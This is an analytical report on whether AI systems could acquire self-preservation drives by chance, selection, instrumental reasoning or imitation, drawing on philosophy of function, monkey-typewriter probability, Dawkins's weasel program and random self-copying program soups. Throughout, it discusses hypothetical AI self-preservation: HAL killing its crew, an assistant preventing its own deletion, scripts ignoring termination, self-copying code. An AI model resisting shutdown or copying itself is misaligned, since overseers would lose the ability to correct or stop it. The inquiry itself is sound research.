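# Whether Self-Preservation and Human-Like Drives Could Arise by Chance in Machines That Never Evolved

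## What the question asks

Animals try to stay alive by fleeing predators, looking for food and pulling back from whatever hurts them. Biologists have good evidence that they do so because ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants, which inherited them. Engineers now build machines that plan, write software and hold conversations, and people have wondered for decades whether such machines might also try to keep themselves running or resist being switched off. Most film portrayals show machines that do. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills crew members after it learns that they plan to disconnect it, and it pleads with the last astronaut as he removes its memory modules.

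Some researchers think the films get the origin of such behaviour wrong. They argue that drives like the will to survive come from evolution by natural selection, and that machines, which did not evolve, will have no such drives unless somebody designs them in. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a version with one more exception. He expects no instinct for self-preservation in AI systems unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. On this view, a machine might still get a survival drive by accident, but that would be about as unlikely as a monkey at a typewriter producing Shakespeare.

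The premise that drives come from evolution can mean two things. It may mean that the drives of every animal examined so far came from evolution, which few biologists would dispute. Or it may mean that only evolution and deliberate design could produce a drive. The conclusion that a machine that never evolved cannot have drives unless someone designs them requires this second, much stronger claim. For comparison, every eye in nature came from evolution and every camera from a designer, but a small hole in a closed shutter can project an upside-down picture of the street onto the opposite wall without either. Whether drives could arise in a similar way depends on what else, besides evolution and design, shapes a machine's behaviour.

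### Three meanings of "by chance"

"By chance" can refer to a random draw, as when a lottery machine drops a ball. Every random draw has a probability distribution, a rule that gives the probability of each possible outcome. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on each face, but a loaded die has different odds, so whether a six is unlikely depends on the die. Similarly, we can't say how improbable it is that the typing monkey will produce Shakespeare until we specify how it hits the keys.

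People also say that something happened "by chance" when nobody intended it. For example, if a lawn lies between a railway station and a large office block, commuters who cut across it are almost certain to wear a path into the grass, though none of them intends to make one.

The phrase can also mean a by-product of a process that selects for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the heart to separate what selection favours from its side effects. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped their owners survive and breed. Hearts therefore exist because of the pumping, and the thump is a side effect. Any pump made of muscle and valves will thump, so the noise is not a matter of luck.

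The same behaviour can be due to chance in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a computer strings symbols together at random and one of the resulting programs blocks its own deletion. That program is a random draw. It is also an unintended outcome, unless the person running the computer was using this random method to look for such a program.

Suppose engineers train a program to play a game in which it earns a point for every second it stays on the board. Training strengthens whatever earns points, so it strengthens staying on the board. The engineers may never have thought about this, in which case the behaviour is unintended. But most training runs would probably produce it, so it is not a matter of luck. Nor is it a by-product, because staying on the board is what raised the score.

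A program trained to predict human writing shows another pattern. Suppose a user tells it that he is about to delete it, and it writes a plea for mercy. Its training favoured only accurate prediction, but people have written a great many such pleas, so it learned to produce them too. The plea is an unintended by-product of the training, yet it may well be the most likely thing for such a program to write.

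If someone says that machines could acquire a survival drive "only by chance" and means that nobody would have planned it, they haven't yet said how likely it is. The comparison with the monkey relies on a random draw, so it applies to machines only if something like a random draw determines how they behave.

### Behaviour, drives and goals

Self-preserving behaviour here means any action that makes a system's continued operation more likely, whatever produces the action. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a bus shows it, and so does a laptop that slows its processor when it overheats. The laptop needs no wish to survive, because it is following a rule that an engineer wrote. That rule covers only temperature, so the laptop does nothing to avoid other dangers, such as being dropped in water.

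A drive is a stable disposition to pursue something across many situations. Hunger sends a person to the fridge at home, to a restaurant in a strange city and to the blackberries when lost in a wood. These actions have little in common except that they end in food. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry bases much of his case on the contrast between evolved creatures, which he says have "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" and a sense of self, and AI systems, whose goals he describes as narrow and dependent on context. This contrast describes the difference between hunger and the laptop's temperature rule well, but it leaves open where a given AI system falls between them. A system might protect itself in two kinds of situation, or in fifty, and only observation can show which.

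A final goal is something pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Someone who plays the piano for pleasure has playing as a final goal. If she saves money for a piano, saving is an instrumental goal, and she would stop if a neighbour gave her one. Staying alive, or staying switched on, can be either kind of goal. The writer Jamie Freestone illustrates the instrumental kind with an imagined AI assistant whose only assignment is to manage somebody's schedule. The assistant can't do this if it is deleted, so a sufficiently competent one might act to prevent its deletion, even if it had no other interest in existing.

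Freestone thinks this gets the order backwards. Anything that fails to keep itself going disappears before it can do anything else, so on his view self-perpetuation is the final goal, or perhaps the only one, and the assistant will go on managing the schedule only if doing so helps it to last. This is partly right about living things, which have been through a few billion years of natural selection, but applied to machines it confuses a condition with a goal. A kettle has to exist to boil water, but it makes no effort to exist; its owner looks after it. An AI system is in much the same position as long as its operators keep paying for its electricity.

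Survival is only one of the drives that people expect or fear in machines. HAL says it is afraid, and the machines in *The Terminator* and similar stories seek dominance. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, lists selfishness, competitiveness and a hunger for power among human vices. Reproduction also belongs among the feared drives, since a program that copies itself to other computers would be harder to remove than one that only resists deletion.

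In animals these drives often occur together, but not always. Pacific salmon swim upriver to breed and then die. A worker honeybee usually dies if she stings a mammal, and she leaves breeding to the queen. Natural selection favours genes that get more copies of themselves into the next generation, and it favours survival only as far as survival helps with that. There is even less reason to expect the drives to always occur together in machines. Staying switched on would help the schedule-managing assistant do its work, but it is much harder to see how rank or offspring would help. Evidence that a machine protects itself is therefore weak evidence that it would seek to dominate or multiply.

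### Whether a drive needs a history

So far, "drive" has meant a pattern in what a system does. Some philosophers would object that a drive must also have a purpose, as an animal's hunger has the purpose of getting food, and that nothing can have a purpose without the right kind of history.

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives the fullest account of this kind. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing a certain job if it is a copy of earlier things that did that job, and it exists because they did. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it, if the producer has its own job and normally does it by making things of this sort. Millikan applies the idea to hearts, mating displays and can openers more than to drives, but it extends easily to drives. The function of hunger is to get food because hungry ancestors ate, survived and passed their hunger on.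 One strength of the account is that a thing can keep its function even when it cannot perform it. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that cannot open cans is still a can opener.

The rival account defines a drive only by present behavior. To test whether an animal has a drive for food, a researcher can hide the food, block the usual path to it and watch whether the animal finds another way to reach it. If the animal does so repeatedly, in varied conditions, it has the drive. How the animal acquired the drive is a separate question.

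In nearly every real case the two accounts agree, since the animals that look for food also descend from animals that looked for food. Philosophers have therefore invented a case in which they disagree. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The strike destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to go on writing his articles, and none of the friends notices anything. Davidson nevertheless held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by his words, writing that "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place."

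Davidson used Swampman to discuss thought and meaning, but the story also applies to drives. If a lorry bears down on Swampman, he jumps aside just as Davidson would have. He also eats when his stomach is empty and locks the door at night. On the dispositional account, he has a survival drive as strong as an ordinary person's. On Millikan's account, his jump has no function, and nothing in him is for keeping him alive, because none of it descends from anything that kept an ancestor alive.

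Many people find that verdict absurd. Millikan anticipated the objection. She discusses an accidental double of her own and compares its apparent heart to fool's gold, which has every outward mark of gold but is something else. She adds that nothing remotely as complex as the double has ever existed without the right kind of history, so in our world the outward marks reliably indicate a function, even though they are not what gives a thing its function. The philosopher Fred Dretske, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that throws together a perfect replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on what looks like the fuel gauge never moves. Dretske argued that the gauge is not broken, though we may want to call it that, because nobody designed it to do anything that it could fail to do.

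Opponents of the historical view reply that scientists need to sort things by what they can cause, in order to explain and predict what happens. At the moment Swampman appears, he has the same causal powers as Davidson, so a science of behaviour has no reason to distinguish them. Defenders of the historical view answer that, by this standard, a dialysis patient's kidneys would not count as kidneys, since they no longer do what kidneys do. That is a real difficulty for medicine, which needs the concept of a failed kidney. It matters less for a question about machines and off switches, where a drive matters only if it affects what the machine does.

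This report uses "drive" in the dispositional sense from here on, because that sense predicts behaviour. The lorry driver can expect Swampman to jump out of the way, whatever his ancestry.

How "drive" is defined affects the inference from evolution. Boudry, relying on a historical account, argues that a language model that misleads its users shows only the appearance of deception, because real deception serves an interest, and interests require a feedback loop in which some variants leave more copies than others. He concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough. But if "drive" is defined as something only such a loop can produce, the sentence "machines that never evolved have no drives" is true by definition, and it can't be used to predict whether a machine will resist a shutdown.

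The historical account also supports the inference less firmly than it may seem to. Millikan extends functions to learned behaviours and artifacts, and several philosophers in her tradition count learning by trial and reward as a kind of selection. If they are right, a trained machine may have the kind of history the account requires, though one much shorter than a billion years. Davidson, whose account of thought was also historical, wrote in a footnote that he did not mean to deny that an accidentally or artificially created object could think. He said Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history".

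One more argument against machines having drives does not depend on their ancestry. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) presents the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's view that a system cares about its existence only if it has to hold itself together. A living cell builds and regulates its own membrane, and falls apart if it stops. A chatbot's writing does nothing to keep it in existence. This may be a correct account of caring, but it does not settle what a machine will do, because a program that cares about nothing could still execute the commands that copy its files to another computer.

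### How a current AI system comes about

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as a series of numbers and combines them with a huge set of stored numbers, the weights, to produce a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Another program picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Engineers write the code for the calculation but not the weights, which almost entirely determine what the model does.

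A model's weights start as random numbers, and its output is gibberish. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. The training program gives it a passage, checks how much probability it assigned to the actual next word, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have increased that probability. The program then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that helps and repeats the process with more text. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost anything that people write, including recipes, court judgments, and the last letters of condemned prisoners.

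Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers, which the model learns to predict in the same way as before. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Scores may come from human raters, from a second model that has learned to predict the raters' scores, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. In many tasks the model works as an agent, issuing commands to a computer and using the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours.

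Training involves randomness in several places, including the starting weights, the order of the texts and the choice among likely next words. This randomness doesn't leave the outcome to luck the way a monkey typing at random does, because training then corrects the model many times. Two models given the same training from different random starting weights end up with different final weights but usually behave much alike.

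The role of design in the question is also unclear. Engineers choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring, but they do not specify each resulting disposition, and nobody can yet identify them all by inspecting the weights. Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly have to judge AI systems from the outside, and he likens them to dog breeders, who for millennia picked the animals they liked without any knowledge of genetics. The comparison is fair, but it makes the clause "unless somebody designs them in" harder to apply, because a breeder who selects for good guard dogs may also get dogs that bite harmless visitors, which the breeder did not intend.

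### Four routes to unplanned self-preservation

Even if nobody deliberately builds self-preserving behaviour into a machine, it could arise by chance, by selection, as a means to an end, or by imitation.

- **Chance:** a random draw happens to produce a system that protects itself.
- **Selection:** some process keeps or copies certain variants more than others, and the variants that protect themselves are among those it favours.
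- **Means to an end:** a system pursues some other goal, and staying in operation helps it to reach that goal.
- **Imitation:** a system learns from records of creatures that protect themselves, and it reproduces what they do.

A single machine's behaviour can come from more than one of these routes. The model that writes a plea for mercy learned to do so by imitation, but if raters then give high marks to moving answers, reinforcement learning will also select for the plea. Only chance resembles the typing monkey, and its odds depend on how many of the possible outcomes would count as a system that protects itself.

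## Monkeys at typewriters

A monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever will type the complete works of Shakespeare with probability 1. Mathematicians call this the infinite monkey theorem. The monkey stands for an idealised process in which every key is equally likely at every press and no press affects any other.

To prove the theorem, cut the monkey's output into blocks as long as the text it is supposed to produce, and treat each block as one try. Let p be the probability that a single try succeeds. For a long text p is tiny, but it is above zero, because each key has some chance of being the right one. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. The blocks don't overlap, so the tries are independent, and the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

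1 − (1 − p)^n

Since 1 − p is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero as n grows, and the whole expression tends to 1. The same proof works for any finite text, and for many monkeys typing at once as well as one monkey typing for longer.

The formula also shows that success becomes likely only once the number of tries reaches about 1/p. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%.

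The French mathematician Émile Borel made the image famous in a physics article, *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (1913). He imagined a million monkeys typing for ten hours a day on a million typewriters, to show how improbable it was that they would reproduce the books of the world's richest libraries within a year. *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys* (Kontoyiannis, 2025) quotes a shortened version of the passage that reads like a prediction that they would. Borel was writing about statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases and liquids by the motion of vast numbers of molecules and does not strictly rule out that a pan of water on a fire will freeze. He used the monkeys again in *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes* (1929) to convey how unlikely such freezing is. He called the monkeys' success extremely improbable, though not impossible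 in the absolute sense, and advised his readers to remember that water on a fire never turns into ice.

In the same lecture, he warned against confusing probability one with certainty. An immortal monkey could press G forever. That outcome has probability zero, but the rules of the thought experiment allow it.

### A finite number of monkeys

Suppose the target is the word "bananas" and the keyboard has 30 keys. The chance of typing the seven letters in one try is 1/30^7, or about 1 in 22 billion. A monkey that presses one key a second, day and night, for 30 years makes about 950 million presses. Almost every press completes a new run of seven letters, so the monkey gets about that many tries. Neighbouring runs share letters, so they aren't strictly independent, but this makes almost no difference for a word that cannot overlap with itself. The monkey therefore has about a 4% chance of typing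 "bananas" in those 30 years, and the average wait for the word is nearly 700 years.

Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, extended the calculation to longer texts and more typists. They kept the 30 keys and the one press per second, and chose chimpanzees, our closest relatives among the apes, as the typists. Each chimpanzee types for a billion seconds, or nearly 32 years. They ignored breeding and food, and assumed that the population stays at its current level of about 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, which they put 10^100 years away.

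For "bananas" they give a single chimpanzee a chance of about 5%, since their typist works slightly longer and they round up. The whole living population would almost certainly type it, taking about 30 hours on average. The living population has a chance of about 2 in 10^20 of typing "I chimp, therefore I am", which has 23 characters, but success is almost certain if their successors carry on until the universe ends. Even then, the chance of typing the children's book *Curious George*, at around 1,800 words, is about 1 in 10^15,042. Shakespeare's works would take, on average, a number of keystrokes nearly seven and a half million digits long.

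The chimpanzees press about 6 × 10^112 keys over the whole life of this universe, enough to make one particular string of 76 characters likely to appear. For a string of 80 characters, the chance is a few in a million. If every chimpanzee typed a thousand times faster, the longest string likely to appear would grow by about two characters. Woodcock accepts that the infinite theorem is true but says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare, Study Finds* that it has "no relevance to our own universe".

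### From keys to bits

A computer stores a program as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so the same arithmetic applies to machines. Suppose a machine's bits are set at random, each as likely to be 0 as 1, and the machine will protect itself only if k particular bits have the right values. The chance that all k are right is one half to the power k, or 2^-k.

If each machine independently has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success among n machines is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p machines, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p.

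| Bits that must be right | Chance for one machine | Machines for an even chance | Machines for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 710 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 730,000 | 3.1 million |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^15 | 7.8 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | 8.8 × 10^29 | 3.8 × 10^30 |

Each extra bit doubles the number of machines needed. A behaviour that needed only 20 lucky bits would turn up quickly, because the three million machines required for a 95% chance is a small number by the standards of consumer electronics. For 100 bits, a factory that made a billion machines every second would need about 120 trillion years to reach the same chance, almost nine thousand times the age of the universe.

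The chance of success depends heavily on k, the number of bits that have to be exactly right. It is easy to overestimate k, because it can be far smaller than the length of the program. If only 20 bits of a 1,000-bit program matter, then 2^980 different programs count as successes, and the chance of hitting one of them at random is still about one in a million. These programs are the target set, meaning all the outcomes that count as the event in question. A large language model's weights take up trillions of bits, but models that start from different random weights usually end up behaving much alike, so a huge number of different settings must produce nearly the same behaviour.

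Nobody knows the value of k for self-preservation, and it must depend on what counts as self-preservation. In a Unix shell script (a list of commands for the computer to run), a single line of 12 characters makes the script ignore the ordinary request to terminate. This is self-preserving behaviour in the sense used here, but it is very weak, because an administrator can still force the script to stop. On a keyboard with 95 characters, the chance of typing that exact line in one try is about 1 in 5 × 10^23. A random typist would need far longer than the age of the universe to produce it, but far less time than to produce *Hamlet*, and other lines would have the same effect. A drive to stay in operation presumably takes much more code, because it would have to find different means in different situations.

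### "It must happen" and "it can never happen"

People draw two opposite conclusions from the monkeys. One is that if engineers build enough machines, one of them will eventually acquire a survival drive by luck. The other is that such a drive is too improbable ever to arise by luck. Each conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold for machines.

The first is wrong if it relies on the infinite theorem alone, because nobody will build an infinite number of machines. "Enough" machines means about 1/p, and in the 100-bit case no civilisation could build that many. Kontoyiannis cites the physicists Kittel and Kroemer, who called the probability of a monkey typing *Hamlet* "zero in any operational sense".

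The tries also have to be independent, which copies of one program are not. Suppose a new design has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that shows up in every copy, and the maker sells a million copies. There is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. If each copy instead had its own independent 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly be flawed. A shared design therefore makes the flaw less likely to appear at all, but much more widespread if it does.

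Finally, the chance of success must not shrink too fast from one try to the next. Suppose the probability of an accident is 1/4 in the first year, and engineers learn enough to halve it every year after that. The yearly probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than 1/2. The probability that the accident ever happens therefore can't exceed 1/2, although an accident is possible every year.

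The second conclusion, that luck will never succeed, is correct for a monkey trying to type Shakespeare. Applying it to a machine requires checking what made the monkey's task so hard.

The monkey had to type one exact text. Kontoyiannis describes the Monkey Shakespeare Simulator, an online project in which computers simulated the monkeys and searched their output for passages from Shakespeare. Its best-known result matched the first 24 characters of a line from *Henry IV*, after a simulated typing time of about 2.7 × 10^39 monkey-years. Shakespeare's works run to about five million characters, so a search that accepts any 24-character passage from them has about five million targets and takes about a five-millionth of the time needed to find one chosen passage. A search for any grammatical English sentence of that length would be much faster still.

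The improbability of an exact outcome proves very little by itself. A well-shuffled deck of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so any particular order is extremely unlikely, but nobody is surprised by the one that comes up because any other would have done just as well. Self-preservation falls somewhere between the case where any outcome counts and the case where only one does. A program might ignore a stop request, copy its files elsewhere or talk its operator out of deleting it, and each of these could be done in many ways. But random programs that do none of them are surely far more common.

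The monkey also hits every key equally often. Kontoyiannis's paper is mainly about an educated monkey, which still types at random but produces only typical English, with common words and normal grammar. He estimates its waiting times using the entropy rate of English, which measures how unpredictable each character is given the ones before it. A uniform choice among 26 letters and a space has an entropy of about 4.75 bits per character. English is much more predictable, since a reader who sees "the complete works of Shakesp" can easily guess the rest. Kontoyiannis uses a figure of 0.863 bits, which other researchers obtained by measuring how well a language model compresses text. A typical English text of L characters then has a probability of about 2^(−0.863L) for the educated monkey, compared with 27^(−L) for the ordinary one.

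At a normal human typing speed, the educated monkey would take about three hours on average to produce "To be or not to be", while the ordinary monkey would take 4.2 × 10^17 years. For the Terminator's "I'll be back", the educated monkey would need less than three minutes and the ordinary monkey about 40 million years. The method is an approximation that works best for long texts, so the times for these short phrases are rough, but no plausible correction would close such large gaps. Even the educated monkey would need 10^42,277 years to type all of *Hamlet*.

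Unequal odds can also make a target harder to hit. Researchers at Plymouth University gave six macaques a keyboard for a month. Kontoyiannis recounts that the macaques produced five pages, mostly of the letter S, and that the leading male hit the keyboard with a stone. Mike Phillips, who directed the university's institute of digital arts, concluded that monkeys "are not random generators". For monkeys like these, the chance of typing "bananas" is probably much lower than 1 in 22 billion, while a page of S's, which an ideal monkey would almost never produce, is nearly certain.

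### Partial credit and the weasel program

The remaining assumption is that a near miss counts for nothing. A monkey that types *Hamlet* with one wrong letter has failed, and its next attempt starts from scratch.

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program he wrote in which a simulated monkey had to type one line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, including spaces, and each can be any of 26 capital letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10^30 years to find the line by guessing whole strings at random.

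Dawkins then changed the program. The new version starts with a random string of 28 characters and copies it many times, with a small chance of an error at each character. It compares the copies with the target and keeps the closest one, even if it is only slightly better than the rest. Then it copies that one, again with errors, and repeats the cycle. In one run the string had become "METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL" by generation 30, and the program reached the full line in generation 43. Another run took 64 generations, according to the philosopher Dallas Willard's critical review, *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*. The program first took about half an hour to finish, and 11 seconds after Dawkins rewrote it in a faster programming language.

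The program's copying errors are as random as the monkey's typing, and the program differs only in which copies it keeps. The blog post *Weasels clouds and biomorphs part I* (2009) compares this to a safe that opens a little for each correct number and lets the person at the dial take some of the money. If the safe has 28 dials with 27 positions each, a thief who learns nothing until all the dials are right has to search about 10^40 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right position, he can set them one at a time, with at most 27 tries per dial, or 756 in all.

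Critics object that the program has its answer built in. Salvo's *The Weasel Program* points out that a programmer chose a distant goal and made the computer aim for it, whereas evolution has no foresight. Dawkins had conceded this in the book, where he called the model misleading in important ways and wrote, "Life isn't like that. Evolution has no long-term goal." He wanted the program to illustrate the difference between a single lucky draw and the accumulation of small improvements, and it does that well. It can't show whether any particular organ could be reached in nature through small improvements.

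Such a path doesn't require a blueprint of the end product, however. In *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996), Dawkins described other programmers' simulations in which spiders' webs evolved. The programs scored each web by the flies it caught, without any description of what a good web looks like, and still produced webs much like those in nature. The programmers chose the scoring method, so this was not natural selection either, but selecting for how well something works is much closer to it than selecting for resemblance to a line of Shakespeare.

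Salvo's other objection is that the intermediate strings have no function. "METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL" is not an English sentence, and natural selection tends to eliminate offspring that don't function. This is a better objection, because the thief in the safe example gets some money at every step, while a half-finished sentence is useless and survives only because the programmer chose to select for it. Whether intermediate stages are useful has to be checked in biology, case by case. Eyes are a favourable case, because living molluscs include species with flat patches of light-sensitive cells, cup-shaped eyes, pinhole eyes and eyes with lenses, and all of these are useful to the animals that have them.

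Partial credit makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. The weasel program is far better than a monkey at finding "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" but much worse at finding any other sentence of that length, because once it has settled on its target, it almost never produces a different one. Training an AI system also gives partial credit, for better predictions or higher rewards. It therefore makes a survival drive more likely than random typing would only if the beginnings of such a drive improve the score. If they lower the score, training makes the drive less likely.

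### The same arithmetic against evolution

Opponents of evolution have long argued that living things are too improbable to have arisen without a designer, an argument much older than Darwin. In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a speaker says that anyone who thinks chance collisions of atoms made the world might as well believe that a heap of letters thrown on the ground would spell out the *Annals* of Ennius, a Roman epic. In an essay that Kontoyiannis cites, Jorge Luis Borges traced the idea from Aristotle and Cicero through Pascal and Swift to the monkeys at typewriters.

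Modern versions replace the letters with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Living things use 20 main kinds, so a protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance origin of life to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747.

This calculation is correct for a single random draw, but evolutionary biologists don't propose that complex proteins or organs arose that way. It treats one exact sequence as the target, although different species often use different sequences for the same job. It also treats a protein that does the job badly as a failure, although such a protein may be far better for an organism than none. Dawkins replied, as quoted in Athenarium's *The Blind Watchmaker*, that each step was simple enough to have arisen by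 chance, but that the whole sequence of steps "constitutes anything but a chance process" because survival is not random.

Time helps evolution because it allows many rounds of selection, each starting from what the last one kept. Some people who accept evolution defend it with the mistaken claim that anything can happen in a few billion years, but Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees could not produce a children's book in 10^100 years.

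The claim that machines could get a survival drive only by a monkey's luck shares an assumption with Hoyle's tornado argument, although the people who make the claim do not oppose evolution. Both arguments assume that without natural selection or design, only a single lucky draw remains. This is true of the monkey by construction, but learning, like natural selection, builds on its earlier results.

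The improbability argument keeps some force at the beginning of evolution, because selection works on things that copy themselves and so can't explain the first of them. Dawkins's reply assumes starting points "sufficiently simple to have come into existence by chance", and whether there were any depends on how complicated the simplest copier has to be. If it needs the equivalent of 20 bits to be right by chance, it will appear almost at once, but if it needs several hundred, it might never appear. Nobody knows the figure for the chemistry of the early Earth. In a computer, researchers can fill the memory with random instructions, run them, and see whether anything starts to copy itself.

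## Random programs that begin to copy themselves

A monkey at a typewriter has to hit every character of a text to produce it. At a computer that runs whatever it types, it only has to type a program that prints the text, and the program may be far shorter than the text. For example, the chance of typing a million zeros directly, as random bits, is 2^-1,000,000. A program that prints them might take only 100 bits, and the chance of typing it is 2^-100. This is still only about 1 in 10^30, but it is 2^999,900 times larger.

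Around 1960 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general measure, algorithmic probability. If coin flips supply the bits, any particular program of n bits has a chance of 2^-n of appearing. The algorithmic probability of an output x adds up these chances for all the programs that produce it:

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x

Suppose one 100-bit program, two 101-bit programs and eight 103-bit programs print the million zeros. Each group contributes 2^-100, so the zeros have a probability of 3 × 2^-100. The formula requires that no complete program be the beginning of a longer one. Otherwise the same coin flips could count towards two programs, and the total over all outputs could exceed 1. With this rule, the total is usually less than 1, because some random programs run forever.

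Few outputs benefit much from this. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. At Kontoyiannis's figure of 0.863 bits per character, Shakespeare's complete works still take more than four million bits after compression, so a monkey typing random programs is still very unlikely to produce them.

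The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single command prints a million zeros. The length of the shortest program for an output can differ only by a limited amount between any two general-purpose languages, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one into programs in the other. But with a translator of 1,000 bits, the output's probability can still differ by a factor of up to 2^1,000. The choice of language hardly matters for an output whose shortest program has millions of bits, but is very important for a behaviour that takes 30 bits in one language and 200 in another.

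### Random neural networks and simple functions

Language models and most other current AI systems are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units connected by weights. Since the weights start out random, we can ask whether a random network also tends to compute something simple.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this on a very small network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units and outputs a single 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 outputs fully describes what the network computes. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded the list each draw produced.

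Some lists came up repeatedly, though ten billion draws would almost certainly not have produced the same list twice if every list had been equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the most common list a chance of about 1 in 90 and makes it some 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest. The full range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude directly. The frequent lists were all simple, meaning that a compression program could shorten them a lot. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger network that sorted photographs.

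Two of the three researchers later studied the question again with new colleagues in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). They used networks with ten layers and a different type of unit, which let them weaken the preference for simplicity by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They drew 100 million sets of weights for each range they tried.

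With the narrowest range, the preference for simple functions almost exactly offset the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the chance of getting any one of them shrinks roughly as 2^-K, so every level of complexity came up about equally often. With the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor, so a random network almost always computed something complex.

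The difference persisted through training. Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 answers until they got them all right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that chose among them with equal probability did no better than guessing on the rest. When the true function was simple, networks with the strong bias toward simple functions did well, and those with the weaker bias did noticeably worse. Both kinds did badly when the true function was very complex.

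These experiments provide little evidence about goals, because a network that answers 128 yes-or-no questions does not act, and its answers do not affect what happens to it next. Extending the results to a survival drive would require showing that a network with such a drive computes a simpler function than networks that do the same job without one. The simplest function gives the same answer to every input, and a robot controlled by it would stand still or move forward until it hit something. During training, a preference for simplicity only helps decide between functions that fit the data, so it would favour a survival drive only if the drive made the data easier to fit.

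### A soup of random programs

Copying is a more promising behaviour to look for in random programs, because a program that copies itself even once or twice can soon lead to many such programs. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, had long worked with programs that copy themselves. In two of the best-known systems, Tierra and Avida, a programmer usually writes the first self-copying program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without a self-copying program.

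Most of the experiments use a modified version of Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands. The modified version, BFF, has ten, which move two markers left or right along a row of bytes, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one marker to the other, and repeat a stretch of commands in a loop. A byte can take 256 values, and the computer skips the ones that are not commands. BFF does not separate a program from the data it works on, so a running program can overwrite any part of itself.

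The experiment begins with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, which the researchers call a primordial soup. The programs contain only two or three commands on average, and most do nothing of interest. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end into a row of 128 bytes. It runs the row from the first byte until the program ends or the computer has read 8,192 characters. Then it cuts the row in half and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes made during the run. In the standard version, the computer also replaces 0.024% of the bytes at random.

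The computer doesn't score the programs or reward copying. It doesn't remove failed programs or add new ones, so the number of programs stays the same. A sequence of bytes can become more common only if running it causes those bytes to overwrite others.

One of the copiers that arose uses a short loop with a read marker and a write marker. The write marker starts at the far end of the partner program. On each pass, the loop moves the write marker one step left, copies the byte at the read marker to that position, and moves the read marker one step right. This writes the program into its partner backwards, but the copy still works because the program's commands read the same in both directions.

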